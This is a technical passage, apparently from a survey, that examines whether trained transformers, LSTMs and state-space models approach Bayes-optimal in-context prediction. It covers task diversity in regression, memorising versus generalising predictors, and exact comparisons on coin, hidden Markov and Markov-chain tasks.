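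In the two-string parity problem, a *curriculum*, which presents easier cases first, could begin with pairs of strings that differ in a single position. The two labels then differ exactly when that position is in S, so the network could learn S one position at a time. Such pairs almost never occur under the full task distribution (about one sequence in 36 million for d = 30).

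## Training on finitely many tasks: which prior does the network learn?

Suppose we train a network only on tosses of two coins, whose biases of 0.2 and 0.8 were drawn from the uniform prior. The posterior predictive for these two coins has the lowest possible training loss, but Laplace's rule is optimal for new coins from the uniform prior. After heads, heads, tails, the two predictions are close, and using the wrong prior adds about 0.02 bits to the expected loss on the next toss, whichever prior is the true one. The difference can be much larger on a new coin. After many tosses of a fair coin, Laplace's rule predicts about 1/2. The two-coin predictor usually gives most weight to whichever of its coins fits the tosses slightly better, so it predicts about 0.2 or 0.8 and loses about 0.32 bits per toss more than Laplace's rule.

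Whether a network is Bayes-optimal depends on the prior, which could be the distribution over the training tasks alone or the wider distribution they were drawn from. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana et al., 2025) calls the posterior predictive under the training-task prior the *memorising predictor* and the one under the wider prior the *generalising predictor*. The memorising predictor minimises the training loss, however many sequences the network sees, because that loss depends only on the training tasks. But people usually want a network that also works on new tasks.

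### Regression with a growing list of tasks

In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) tested which of these predictors a transformer learns. Each task was a linear regression with a hidden vector w of eight coefficients and noise of variance 0.25. Before training, they drew M such vectors from a standard normal distribution and kept them fixed. M is the *task diversity*. For every training sequence, they picked one of the M vectors at random and generated 16 examples with new inputs and new noise. The network therefore never saw the same sequence twice, even when M was small. They trained the network with squared loss to predict each target from the preceding examples.

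Both optimal predictors have exact formulas. The memorising predictor estimates w by a weighted average of the M listed vectors, in which vector wᵢ has a weight proportional to

exp(−(1/2σ²) Σⱼ (yⱼ − wᵢ·xⱼ)²),

where σ² is the noise variance and the sum runs over the examples so far. The generalising predictor is ridge regression,

w = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹Xᵀy,

where X contains the inputs and y the targets. For instance, in one dimension, suppose the list contains only w = 1 and w = −1, and the context is the single example x = 1, y = 0.6. The memorising predictor gives the first task a weight of 0.992 and estimates a slope of 0.98. Ridge regression estimates 0.6/1.25 = 0.48.

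The main network had eight layers and trained for 500,000 steps on batches of 256 sequences. With up to about 64 training tasks, its error on those tasks closely matched the memorising predictor's, and its error on new tasks was much higher than ridge regression's. With more training tasks, its errors on both training and new tasks moved towards those of ridge regression. With 32,768 (2¹⁵) training tasks, it did as well as ridge regression even on tasks halfway between two training tasks, where the memorising predictor did badly.

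Raventós and colleagues then doubled and quadrupled the batch size, which gave the network more sequences from each task. When the number of tasks was below a threshold between 2¹⁴ and 2¹⁵, this brought the network closer to the memorising predictor. Above the threshold, it brought the network closer to ridge regression, even though the extra data came from the same list of tasks. Doubling the number of training steps instead gave the same threshold.

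The threshold was roughly 2¹⁴, 2¹⁵ and 2¹⁶ tasks in 8, 16 and 32 dimensions, so it grew about in proportion to the dimension, whereas the number of tasks needed to cover the space of possible tasks grows exponentially with the dimension. The threshold also appeared when the coefficients came from a Laplace distribution, for which ridge regression is not optimal. With this distribution, the network approached the accuracy of one trained on unlimited tasks.

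### Why a higher training loss can be better

A network that matches ridge regression after training on 32,768 tasks has not minimised its training loss, because the memorising predictor has a lower loss on those tasks. But the memorising predictor still does poorly on new tasks. In eight dimensions, a new random vector is typically about 0.9 away from the nearest of 32,768 others. A predictor that used this nearest vector would have an expected squared error of about 0.8 on the noiseless target, compared with about 0.3 for ridge regression after 15 examples.

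This is another case of a negative optimisation error. If the Bayes gap is measured against the wider distribution and the network is large enough to compute both predictors, the approximation error is zero. The memorising predictor minimises the training loss, and its extra loss on new tasks is the estimation error. If training ends at ridge regression instead, the optimisation error exactly cancels the estimation error. The same network has a positive Bayes gap when measured against the training list.

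Raventós and colleagues call the network's behaviour "non-Bayesian" because it departs from the optimal predictor for the training list. Wurgaft and colleagues reply that in-context learning can be Bayesian or not depending on the assumptions, since ridge regression is the Bayesian predictor for the wider distribution. This disagreement is about the choice of prior. There is also disagreement about why training stops short of the memorising predictor and whether it would eventually reach it.

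### Unfinished training

The simplest explanation is that training ended too early. With few enough training tasks, a network first approaches ridge regression and later shifts towards the memorising predictor. Raventós and colleagues measured when this shift happened in a smaller, four-layer network. Up to about 2¹⁰ tasks, the time to the shift grew roughly as M^0.47, where M is the number of tasks, so quadrupling the tasks almost doubled it.

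With more tasks, the distance to ridge regression kept falling until the end of training, even in runs of two million steps, so any turn would come later than the power law predicts. The small network's threshold, between 2¹¹ and 2¹² tasks, did not change when training was four times as long. Raventós and colleagues take this as evidence that the learning dynamics differ above the threshold. They acknowledge that their runs were finite and that the learning rate (the step size) decreased towards the end, so a much later turn remains possible.

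They also trained networks from the same random start on finite lists and on unlimited tasks, then averaged the weights of one network of each kind. The averaged network's training loss was nearly as low as that of the two originals when the list had about 2¹³ tasks or more, but much higher when the list was shorter. Networks trained on long lists therefore seem to end in the same region of the loss landscape as networks trained on unlimited tasks, but this doesn't show that they would stay there with more training.

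Wurgaft and colleagues dispute that networks above the threshold only get closer to the generalising predictor. They measure the relative distance

1/2 + [d(network, generalising) − d(network, memorising)] / [2 d(generalising, memorising)],

which is 0 at the generalising predictor and 1 at the memorising one. Suppose the two predictors are a distance of 1 apart, and a network moves from distances of 0.5 and 1.0 to distances of 0.4 and 0.7. It has come closer to the generalising predictor, but its relative distance has risen from 0.25 to 0.35. In their regression experiments with 256 and 512 tasks, the networks were approaching both predictors, and the memorising one faster. Wurgaft and colleagues present this as a refutation, and expect the networks to turn away from ridge regression if training continues long enough. However, these lists are much shorter than those at which Raventós and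 colleagues found a threshold, and their small network did turn back on lists of this length. The threshold depends on the network and its training, so the two experiments are not directly comparable, but the refutation is weaker than it sounds.

The shift during training from ridge regression towards the memorising predictor is well established. Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, trained two-layer transformers on eight-dimensional regression with lists of 1 to 2¹⁵ tasks, and also with unlimited tasks. One task was on every list, so they could compare all the networks on sequences from that task. They plotted how the predictions changed during training using principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data varies most. With intermediate numbers of tasks, the networks' predictions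 moved towards those of ridge regression before reaching those of the memorising predictor. Their error on new tasks fell and then rose again, so training such a network for as long as its training loss kept improving would make it worse on new tasks.

Carroll and colleagues credit Panwar and colleagues with first observing this in regression. They also describe a similar result in classification by Singh and colleagues, whose transformers first used the labels in the context and later relied on memorised labels. For classification, Nguyen and Reddy propose that networks learn to use the context faster than they memorise labels. Another possible explanation, from Chan and colleagues, is that using the context is more accurate for rare classes until the network has seen enough examples of them.

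Power and colleagues found that transformers trained on modular arithmetic can memorise their training examples first and find the general rule only much later, a pattern called *grokking*. The general rule also fits those examples, so the network can switch to it without raising its training loss. In regression on a finite list of tasks, however, switching from memorisation to ridge regression would raise the training loss.

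### Limited capacity

A network might also fail to memorise a long list because it is too small. The thresholds of the two networks fit this explanation. Based on the sizes that Raventós and colleagues report, the main network's layers contain about 1.6 million weights, eight times as many as the small network's 200,000 or so, and its threshold is also about eight times as high. Making the small network wider or deeper raised its threshold. But making the main network wider did not raise its threshold, so the number of weights can't be the whole explanation.

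A blurred memory of the task list does not explain the transformer's accuracy on new tasks. A network too small to store the list exactly might form such a memory, so Raventós and colleagues replaced each listed task in the memorising predictor's prior with a normal distribution centred on that task, choosing the width that gave the best predictions on new tasks. With 2¹³ or more tasks in the list, the transformer still did better than this modified predictor.

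Capacity could still matter in another way, which the test does not rule out. A network that cannot store the list of training tasks may learn ridge regression instead, which doesn't need the list. Raventós and colleagues do not show that their network could compute the memorising predictor for 2¹⁵ tasks. The most direct method would compare the context with each task separately, using one hidden unit per task. If the network has GPT-2's usual proportions, each feed-forward layer has only 512 hidden units. Part of the network's Bayes gap on the training list may therefore be approximation error, which more training would not remove.

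*Weight decay*, which shrinks all the weights slightly at every step, lowered the threshold without changing the size of the network. It also made predictions above the threshold less accurate. The lower threshold suggests that the outcome depends on which solutions training favours, as well as on which ones the network can represent.

### Simplicity traded against loss

Wurgaft and colleagues explain both the threshold and the turn by a preference for simple solutions. They model the whole course of training as Bayesian inference about which predictor to use. In the model, the network's prediction is a weighted average of the memorising and generalising predictions. If p is the weight of the memorising one after n training steps, then

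log [p/(1 − p)] = c n^(1−a) ΔL − ΔK.

Here ΔL is the memorising predictor's advantage in average training loss, and ΔK is a penalty for its greater complexity. Wurgaft and colleagues estimate each predictor's complexity by compressing the code and data it needs and raising the compressed size to a power b. They make the penalty proportional to the difference between the two estimates, and fit a, b and c to the behaviour of trained networks.

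Early in training n is small, so the penalty dominates and the network generalises. Later the loss term grows, and the network switches to memorising at about

n = [ΔK / (c ΔL)]^(1/(1−a)) steps.

A longer list raises ΔK because there is more to store, and lowers ΔL because the two predictors become more alike. If a = 1/2 and a longer list doubles ΔK and halves ΔL, the switch takes 16 times as long to happen. Wurgaft and colleagues find in experiments that the time to the switch grows faster than linearly with the number of tasks. On this account, the threshold is the number of tasks above which the switch would take longer than the training run. A network trained on more tasks than that would still memorise them eventually, although the time could be practically infinite.

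They tested the model on linear regression, on classification, and on draws of coloured balls from urns, which extend the coin problem to more than two outcomes and for which the generalising predictor is again Laplace's rule. They trained sets of 11 networks on lists of different lengths and fitted the three constants separately for each set. On average, the model explained 97% of the variance in the regression networks' predictions. In all three settings, its values of p correlated with the measured relative distances at 0.98 or higher. Wider feed-forward layers led to more memorisation, which the model captured with a smaller value of b and therefore a smaller penalty on complex solutions. The effects of capacity and of a preference for simplicity are thus hard to separate.

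The impressive fit does not show that gradient descent performs this inference. Wurgaft and colleagues assume the preference for simplicity and a loss that falls as a power of training time. The compressed size of a program is only a rough guide to what is simple for a transformer. In three classification experiments, they had to multiply the estimated size of the generalising predictor's code by five to get a good fit.

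The networks also did not always complete the switch to the memorising predictor. With a constant learning rate, many levelled off before they reached it, and the model does not predict this plateau. Lowering the learning rate during training sometimes helped, but the result was sensitive to the schedule. In regression, it worked when the learning rate rose over the first 500 steps before falling, but failed when the rise took 5,000 steps.

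Carroll and colleagues also propose an explanation based on a changing balance between loss and complexity. They measure the complexity of the network, not of a computer program with the same output, using the *local learning coefficient*, which reflects how much the weights can vary without raising the loss much. They report that their measurements support the explanation.

A preference for simplicity best explains why the networks learn ridge regression first on task lists of intermediate length, which they are demonstrably able to memorise. For the longest lists, the experiments do not show whether the networks would switch to memorising very late in training or are too small to memorise.

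### What statistical theory predicts

Wakayama and Suzuki's bound on the Bayes gap, r^(−2α/d) + r/(TN) + 1/N, gives a rough estimate of how much data training needs when each of the N sequences of length T has a newly drawn task. The first term is the approximation error, and the second is the error from learning the r features from TN observations in total. The last term depends only on the number of tasks sampled, because longer sequences give more information about those tasks but none about the others.

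With the best choice of r, the first two terms combine to (TN)^(−2α/(d+2α)). For eight inputs and one target, d is 9, and the smoothness α is at most 1, so halving this part of the bound takes at least 45 times as much data. Wakayama and Suzuki tested the general form of the bound on GPT-2 networks. A formula that combined N and T accounted for 91% of the variation in the measured Bayes gaps, while formulas with N or T alone accounted for 3% or less.

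The rest of the error is posterior variance. Wakayama and Suzuki study it for priors that mix several families of tasks, such as linear and nonlinear functions. If the families are different enough, the posterior variance is at most the worst-case error of the best method for the true family, plus a term that shrinks exponentially with the number of examples. In their experiments, about three examples were often enough to identify the family.

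The theorem doesn't determine which predictor the network of Raventós and colleagues should learn. If the prior is the list of training tasks, N is the number of training sequences, which is at least 128 million. With so much data, the exact minimiser of the training loss should be close to the memorising predictor, provided the network can represent it. If the prior is the wider distribution, the theorem does not apply, because many sequences share a task and so are not independent draws from that prior. In either case, the bound is for the exact minimiser of a uniform-attention network, so it assumes the optimisation premise, which is in doubt here.

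Prior-data fitted networks (PFNs) avoid the problem of a finite list because a simulator can draw a new task for every dataset. Nagler (2023), in *Statistical Foundations of Prior-Data Fitted Networks*, shows that their ideal weights give the closest approximation to the posterior predictive that the architecture allows, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. With m simulated datasets, Nagler expects the weights that minimise the training loss to differ from the ideal ones by order 1/√m. Near a smooth minimum, this raises the population loss by order 1/m, the same rate as the 1/N in Wakayama and Suzuki's bound. Nagler also assumes exact minimisation here, but notes that in practice the optimum "is never reached", since large PFNs usually pass over their training data only once.

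A PFN's predictions may also stop corresponding to any prior when a dataset is larger than those in training. Nagler splits a PFN's error on a fixed task into variance (how much the prediction changes from one random dataset to another) and bias (the error that remains on average). As a dataset grows, attention gives each example less weight, so the variance goes to zero whatever the network has learned, but the bias may not go to zero. Nagler tested an early version of TabPFN, which was trained on datasets of at most 1,023 rows. Its variance kept falling in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of rows, but its bias stopped falling at about 1,000 rows. When Nagler gave it only the rows nearest to the query, its bias continued to fall, though its variance was slightly higher.

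*How Many Pretraining Tasks Are Needed for In-Context Learning of Linear Regression?* (Wu, Zou et al., 2023) analyses training itself rather than assuming that it reaches the minimum. The network is the linear attention layer that Zhang and colleagues studied, except that a single trained d × d matrix replaces the product of the value and key–query weights, which makes the loss convex. Stochastic gradient descent takes one step on each of M independent tasks, with a decreasing step size. The trained layer's loss exceeds that of the best such layer by at most the error that gradient descent would still have with unlimited tasks, plus a term of order D/M, up to logarithmic factors. The effective dimension D is at most d², and much smaller if the inputs vary mainly in a few directions. With eight-dimensional inputs, D is at most 64, so a few thousand tasks would make the D/M term small.

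That is fewer than the 2¹⁴ to 2¹⁵ tasks at the threshold of Raventós and colleagues, but the two numbers measure different things. Wu and colleagues' number is how many tasks are needed to estimate at most d² parameters in a layer that has almost no capacity to memorise. In one dimension without noise, if every training sequence comes from a single task with nonzero coefficient w, the layer's expected squared error is w² times its average error over all tasks. The same weight minimises both errors, so training on one task gives the same predictor as training on all of them. A deep transformer can memorise its training tasks, and the threshold is the number of tasks at which it stops doing so within a given training run.

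The trained layer never becomes ridge regression, although Wu and colleagues describe it as nearly Bayes-optimal. Their theorem shows that the layer's error is within a constant factor of ridge regression's when training and test contexts have similar lengths and the signal is not too strong compared with the noise. The layer can do much worse on shorter contexts. If the variances of the inputs fall as 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on, and the test contexts are 100 times shorter than those in training, its error is ten times that of ridge regression, up to constant factors. The convergence result also depends on training a single matrix. Wu and colleagues leave open how many tasks training would need with ordinary attention weights, for which the loss is not convex.

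## Trained networks compared with exact answers on discrete sequences

If every training sequence comes from a newly drawn task, a network has no list of tasks to memorise and only one prior to learn. If we can also compute the posterior predictive for that prior, we can measure how close the trained network's predictions come to it.

### How the comparison works

After training a network, researchers freeze its weights, give it and the Bayesian predictor the same new sequences, and average the difference in their log losses. When the sequences come from the training distribution, this average estimates the Bayes gap.

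If the correct probability of heads is 0.6, a prediction of 0.61 adds about 0.0003 bits to the expected loss, and a prediction of 0.65 adds about 0.008. A gap of a few thousandths of a bit per toss therefore corresponds to errors of a few percentage points in the predicted probability.

Fresh tasks keep the estimation error small, but some remains because training ends after a finite number of sequences. Approximation error and optimisation error are harder to separate, but repeated runs help. If two runs of the same architecture reach different population losses, the architecture allows the lower one, so the difference cannot be approximation error.

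### Coins, dice and bandits

Mikulik and colleagues trained small LSTMs on ten prediction tasks: coins and three-sided dice with three different priors each, and exponentially and normally distributed numbers with two each. Every sequence had 20 observations, and at most three numbers summarise everything relevant in it. They also used four bandit tasks, in which the network repeatedly chooses between two slot machines with unknown payouts. An optimal policy is also computable for bandits, but there can be more than one, so they compared rewards instead of probabilities.

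After training, the networks' predictions and rewards were almost the same as those of the Bayes-optimal agents on all 14 tasks. The ten runs for each task differed early in training but all converged to the same behaviour. Mikulik and colleagues describe the Bayes-optimal solution as a fixed point of training. Convergence from ten random starts is stronger evidence that training finds this solution than the fixed point alone, since local minima are fixed points too.

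A layer of three units is in principle enough for the prediction tasks, but the smallest networks needed more training and converged less smoothly, so Mikulik and colleagues used 32 units. Feed-forward networks that saw only the last few observations did much worse than the LSTM. On some tasks, a window covering the whole sequence almost closed the gap, but on others, widening the window stopped helping earlier.

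Mikulik and colleagues then asked whether the networks also compute the way the Bayesian agents do. They treated both as state machines, which update a state after every input. For coins, the Bayesian state is the counts of heads and tails, while the LSTM's state is a list of 64 numbers. Machine A *simulates* machine B if B's states can be translated into A's states so that the translation stays correct after every further input and preserves the outputs.

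They compressed the LSTM's state to as many principal components as the Bayesian state has numbers, then trained a small network to translate between the two. On new sequences, translating LSTM states into Bayesian states gave accurate states and nearly the right outputs, but translating Bayesian states into LSTM states sometimes gave clearly wrong outputs.

Mikulik and colleagues think the reason is that the LSTM's memory is not minimal. The sequences heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads have the same counts but may leave the LSTM in two different states. If so, no translation from counts to LSTM states can be exact. The method may also add to the errors, because it replaces all the components that the compression discarded with their average values.

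Mikulik and colleagues say their result holds "when optimal policies are in the search space, and training converges to those policies". They warn that either premise, realisability or successful optimisation, can fail on more complex tasks.

### Coins whose bias changes

Optimal prediction on the tasks above requires only a few running totals. In *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions*, Genewein, Delétang and colleagues (2023) studied a harder problem, in which the coin's bias changes abruptly during the sequence and the network is not told when. They name the same two conditions, realisability and convergence, and test them together.

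In their main prior, the coin's bias changes at the midpoint of a sequence of 256 tosses with probability 1/2. If it does, the same rule applies separately to each half, and so on. A sequence has four changes on average. Each new bias is drawn from a prior under which the optimal predicted probability of heads, for a coin with constant bias, is (heads + 1/2)/(tosses + 1).

A sequence of four tosses shows how the Bayesian predictor works. Suppose the first two are heads. If there is no change at the midpoint, the probability of a third head is 5/6. If there is a change, it is 1/2. Two heads in a row are somewhat more likely without any change, so the posterior probability of no change at the midpoint is 6/11. The prediction is

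(6/11)(5/6) + (5/11)(1/2) = 15/22 ≈ 0.68.

There are about 2 × 10⁴⁵ ways to divide a sequence of 256 tosses. An algorithm called partition tree weighting averages over all of them efficiently by exploiting the repeated halving.

Genewein and colleagues trained simple recurrent networks, LSTMs, versions of both with an added stack memory, and transformers, training each from ten random starts. The best run of every architecture came close to the optimal loss, although the simple recurrent network had a slightly larger error. The architectures differed more in their median runs. Since the best runs show what each architecture can do, a worse run's extra loss must come from training.

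With a second prior, under which the bias changes after m tosses with probability 1/(2m), every run of every architecture matched the exact algorithm almost perfectly. So the same networks and training method reached the optimum more reliably for some priors than for others.

Networks trained on sequences of 256 tosses did progressively worse than the exact algorithm on longer sequences of up to 4,096 tosses, though LSTMs lost the least accuracy. Part of this gap arises because the prior is different for longer sequences. In a sequence of 512 tosses, a change is most likely after toss 256, where the training sequences ended. One LSTM still behaved as if a change were likely after toss 128, and again after toss 384. These expectations fit the training distribution, so the errors are not evidence that the network failed to learn the Bayesian predictor for 256 tosses.

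The networks also slightly outperformed partition tree weighting when segment lengths came from a uniform distribution instead. This advantage tended to be smaller for networks that matched the exact algorithm more closely on the training prior.

### Universal predictors

Another extension lets the length of the relevant history vary. For example, the next symbol might depend only on the current symbol if that is a 1, but on the previous symbol as well if the current one is a 0. A tree can represent such a rule, and an algorithm called context-tree weighting averages over all trees up to a given depth. Feder and Urbanke report that Grau-Moya and colleagues trained transformers and LSTMs on random tree sources in *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024), and that both reached the loss of context-tree weighting.

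They also report that Zhou and colleagues constructed a transformer that computes context-tree weighting exactly, which proves that transformers can represent the algorithm. In experiments, Zhou and colleagues found that two or more layers are enough to learn the task, which is evidence that training can succeed.

Grau-Moya and colleagues also had the more ambitious goal of approximating Solomonoff's predictor, which averages over all computer programs and gives more weight to short ones. This predictor is incomputable, so there is no exact answer to compare a network with.

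### Elimination and hidden Markov models

*The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (Agarwal, Dalal and Misra, 2025) makes the boldest claim of accuracy, that small transformers reproduce exact Bayesian posteriors. In its first task, every sequence has a new random one-to-one pairing of 20 inputs with 20 outputs. Once 17 pairs are known, a new input must go with one of the three remaining outputs, so each has a probability of 1/3. There are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible pairings, too many for a network to memorise.

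The second task uses *hidden Markov models*, in which a system moves at random between hidden states and emits a symbol at each step. The Bayesian predictor updates the probability of each state, first for a possible move and then for the new symbol. Suppose the system switches between two states, A and B, with probability 0.1 at each step. State A emits a 1 with probability 0.8, and B with probability 0.2. If both states are equally likely at the start, a 1 raises the probability of A to 0.8. The possible move lowers it to 0.74, and a second 1 raises it to about 0.92.

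Agarwal and colleagues used hidden Markov models with five states and five symbols, with new probabilities for every sequence. They gave the network those probabilities in a header, so it had to infer the hidden state but not the hidden Markov model. This makes the problem different from the in-context tasks in the rest of this literature.

The main measure was the average difference between the entropy of the network's prediction and that of the exact posterior. It was 0.003 bits for pairings and 0.000075 bits for hidden Markov models. Different predictions can have the same entropy, as probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 do when swapped, so a second comparison used the full distributions.

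For hidden Markov models, they report a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.00011 nats and a total variation distance of 0.018. These values are incompatible, because by Pinsker's inequality the total variation distance is at most the square root of half the divergence, or about 0.0074 here. At least one of the reported values must be wrong or refer to different data.

The word "exact" is not warranted. An error of 0.003 bits is thousands of times larger than the rounding noise of single-precision arithmetic, which carries about seven significant digits, although Agarwal and colleagues argue that the error is smaller than the noise. In a comparison of architectures, a second transformer of almost the same size had an error of 0.049 bits on hidden Markov models, about 650 times that of the first. Such close agreement evidently depends on details of the architecture or its training.

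Errors also grew beyond the training length. The best network, trained on sequences of 20 observations, had its average error rise from 0.000075 bits to 0.0125 bits on sequences of 30 and 0.029 bits on sequences of 50. The network seems to have learned a method that still works fairly well on longer sequences but doesn't apply the same update at every position. A filter that applied the same accurate update at every step would not usually get worse, because new observations soon correct small errors in an earlier belief. Agarwal and colleagues instead take the smooth rise as evidence that the network learned a general recursive rule.

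A feed-forward network with about as many weights failed completely at the pairing task, with an entropy error of 1.85 bits. If inputs can repeat within a sequence, as the reported results for repeated inputs imply, always giving each of the 20 outputs a probability of 1/20 would produce almost exactly the same error, so the network had apparently learned nothing from the context.

The reason is unclear because Agarwal and colleagues describe the feed-forward network's input in two ways. When describing the design, they say the network receives all the previous tokens at once. It could then have learned to rule out outputs that had already appeared, which only requires summing indicators over positions, so the failure would be in optimisation. When discussing a different task, they say such networks process each position independently. Equal probabilities would then be the best prediction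 the network could make, and the whole gap would be approximation error.

### Structure shared across contexts

In most of these tasks, either a few counts are enough for good predictions or the relevant rule is in the input. Feder and Urbanke test whether transformers can also discover how different parts of a sequence are related. They measure *regret*, a predictor's expected loss minus that of a predictor told the hidden task. The Bayesian predictor also has regret, because it must learn about the task from the sequence. The Bayes gap is the network's regret minus the Bayesian predictor's.

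A two-layer transformer trained on coins with biases of 0.2 and 0.8 had a total gap from the Bayes-optimal predictor of 0.0017 bits over 256 predictions, about the size of the statistical error. When tested on the same kind of coins, a second network trained on the uniform prior had a total loss 2.293 bits higher than the first. The difference between the Bayesian predictors for the two priors was 2.290 bits.

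Next, they used Markov chains with 64 symbols, each of which stands for a pair of numbers from 1 to 8. The two numbers follow independent chains, so a predictor that uses this structure has to estimate only 112 free probabilities, compared with 4,032 for an unrestricted chain. When each symbol stood for the same pair in every sequence, two-layer transformers were within 0.009 bits of the Bayesian predictor after 1,024 symbols. The largest gap, 0.124 bits, occurred earlier in the sequence. Four-layer networks with the same amount of training kept the largest gap below 0.05 bits.

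The problem is harder when the correspondence between labels and values is hidden. Feder and Urbanke used 16 labels, one for each pair of a first value (two possibilities) and a second value (eight possibilities), and reshuffled the labels for every sequence. A network must work out which labels share a value while also estimating the transition probabilities.

For every possible correspondence, the Bayesian predictor decodes the sequence into two chains, applies Laplace's rule to each chain and multiplies the predictions. It then averages the results, weighting each correspondence by how probable it makes the observed sequence. The number of correspondences that differ in more than the names of the values is 259,459,200, which is few enough to sum over exactly.

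The table gives the results of two runs for each setting.

| Predictor | Training sequences (millions) | Regret after 1,024 symbols (bits) | Total gap over 1,024 predictions (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian | – | 0.038 | 0 |
| 2 layers | 6.4 | 0.143 and 0.134 | 108 and 105 |
| 2 layers | 25.6 | 0.128 and 0.120 | 100 and 99 |
| 4 layers | 6.4 | 0.109 and 0.075 | 94 and 56 |
| 4 layers | 25.6 | 0.107 and 0.056 | 89 and 37 |
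| 8 layers | 25.6 | 0.040 and 0.040 | 9.6 and 8.5 |

A Bayesian predictor that ignores the pairs and treats the labels as an ordinary 16-state chain has a regret of 0.124 bits. The two-layer networks did about as well, so they apparently made little use of the hidden structure. The eight-layer networks came within 0.0024 bits of the full Bayesian predictor by the end.

Feder and Urbanke attribute the two-layer result to limited capacity, because four times as much training closed only a small part of the gap. But a long plateau, like those described earlier for Markov chains, would look similar. Two four-layer runs with 25.6 million sequences ended at regrets of 0.107 and 0.056 bits, so the random start and training data can matter a great deal. The architecture therefore allows a regret of about 0.056 bits or less, and at least 0.05 bits of the first run's gap is not approximation error.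 The eight-layer networks also differ from the others in width, training time and learning-rate schedule, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of depth.

Regret was larger earlier in the sequence. For the eight-layer networks, it was 0.022 to 0.025 bits after 256 symbols, about ten times its final value. Feder and Urbanke suggest that this stage is the hardest because many correspondences have been ruled out but more than one is still possible. Over a whole sequence, the networks' total loss was about nine bits higher than the Bayesian predictor's, so the Bayesian predictor typically gives the sequence about 500 times as high a probability. By comparison, not knowing the correspondence adds 27.5 bits to the Bayesian predictor's own loss.

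In another family of sources, the transition probabilities out of every symbol are variations on one unknown base distribution, so seeing what follows one symbol also helps predict what follows the others. After 64 symbols, two-layer networks had gaps of up to 0.22 bits, while eight-layer networks with more training were within 0.007 bits. For long sequences, Feder and Urbanke had to approximate the Bayesian predictions by random sampling, with a numerical error of up to about 0.002 bits, so gaps much smaller than that cannot be measured reliably.

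Networks were also trained on an equal mixture of three 64-symbol families without being told which family a sequence came from. After four symbols, four-layer networks differed from the Bayesian average over the families by 0.005 and 0.003 bits.

### Four tests beyond average loss

A network with a small average gap could still respond differently from the Bayesian predictor in particular situations. Feder and Urbanke therefore ran four more tests without retraining the networks, using the Bayesian predictor to calculate the expected response in each.

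The first test used the 64-symbol chains but shuffled the symbols, so that the pairs no longer followed independent chains. To see the effect, suppose that each symbol is a pair (u, v), that v is a fair coin toss each time, and that the next u always equals the current v. The next pair then has only one bit of uncertainty. A predictor that treats u and v as separate chains finds no pattern in either and loses two bits per symbol, however long the sequence is. In general, its regret approaches

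H(u′ | u) + H(v′ | v) − H(u′, v′ | u, v),

where H is entropy and the primes mark the next pair.

For one setting of the source, this formula predicts a permanent regret of 2.237 bits. After 1,024 symbols, the Bayesian predictor's regret was 2.299 bits and the two-layer transformer's was 2.309. The Bayesian predictor had not yet reached its limit, so the relevant difference is the one between the two predictors, about 0.01 bits. On unshuffled sequences, the transformer's regret was 0.066 bits. It therefore made nearly the same large error as the Bayesian predictor on sequences it would almost never see in training. After 32 symbols, however, its regret was 0.209 bits higher than the Bayesian predictor's. With four layers, the difference fell to 0.062 bits.

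The second test replaced one or both of the transition matrices after 256 symbols. By the Bayesian calculation, two new matrices should add exactly twice as much regret as one. At the end of the sequence, one new matrix had added 0.173 bits to the transformer's regret and two had added 0.350. This test is weaker than it looks because, as Feder and Urbanke point out, any predictor that treats the two chains separately and in the same way would show the doubling, whether or not it was Bayesian.

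The third test measured predictions after a symbol that had not occurred before. If all symbols share a base distribution, the rest of the sequence still helps predict the next one. In one setting, the Bayesian predictor's loss after 64 symbols was 0.799 bits lower than that of uniform guessing, and the transformer's was 0.793 bits lower. When the base distribution was known to be uniform, the best prediction was also uniform, and the transformer's prediction was almost exactly uniform.

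In the last test, Feder and Urbanke measured how much the order of symbols helps prediction by comparing pairs of networks, one trained on ordinary sequences and one on shuffled sequences. The network trained on shuffled sequences could learn only how often symbols occur. On one source, using the order lowered the loss after 64 symbols by 0.263 bits for the networks and 0.262 for the corresponding Bayesian predictors. When the order carried no information, using it raised the loss, as the theory predicts, but the increase after 32 symbols was 0.061 to 0.067 bits for the networks and only 0.031 for the Bayesian predictors.

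The coin networks show more clearly that a network can differ from the Bayesian predictor outside its training distribution. Feder and Urbanke tested the network trained on biases of 0.2 and 0.8 on a coin that switched from 0.2 to 0.8 after 128 tosses. A hundred tosses after the switch, the network's regret was about 0.17 bits lower than the Bayesian predictor's, although the two had been almost indistinguishable on ordinary sequences.

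A likely explanation is that the training loss hardly depends on exact counts here. The posterior odds in favour of the 0.8 coin are 4 to the power of heads minus tails. After 128 tosses of the 0.2 coin, tails lead by about 77, so the Bayesian predictor needs about 128 tosses of the new coin before it favours that coin. A counter that could not record a lead larger than ten would almost always make the same predictions on ordinary sequences, but would need only about 17 tosses after the switch. The network adapted much more slowly than that, but errors in counting larger leads would barely affect its training loss. The uniform-prior network, for which the exact counts always affect the prediction, stayed within 0.009 bits of the Bayesian predictor in the same kind of test.

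### LSTMs, transformers and state-space models

*State-space models* are a third kind of sequence model. Like recurrent networks, they keep a state of fixed size, but they update it by a linear rule,

sₜ = Aₜsₜ₋₁ + Bₜxₜ.

In *selective* models such as Mamba, the matrices Aₜ and Bₜ depend on the current input, so the model can keep or discard information based on that input.

Agarwal and colleagues compared four architectures on pairings, hidden Markov models and a recall task. In the recall task, the network receives 16 cue-target pairs and must then output the target for one of the cues.

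| Architecture | Pairings: entropy error (bits) | Hidden Markov models: entropy error (bits) | Recall: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.007 | 0.049 | 100% |
| Mamba | 0.010 | 0.024 | 97.8% |
| LSTM | 0.009 | 0.411 | 0.5% |
| Feed-forward | 1.85 | 0.40 | chance |

They conclude that LSTMs can only accumulate evidence about something fixed, that Mamba can also track a changing hidden state, and that only transformers can retrieve arbitrary items from the context as well. Genewein and colleagues' results contradict the claim about LSTMs. Their LSTMs learned to predict coins with changing biases almost optimally, which requires updating beliefs about a changing hidden quantity. The hidden Markov task is harder in one respect, because the rule for updating beliefs differs between sequences and the network has to get it from the header.

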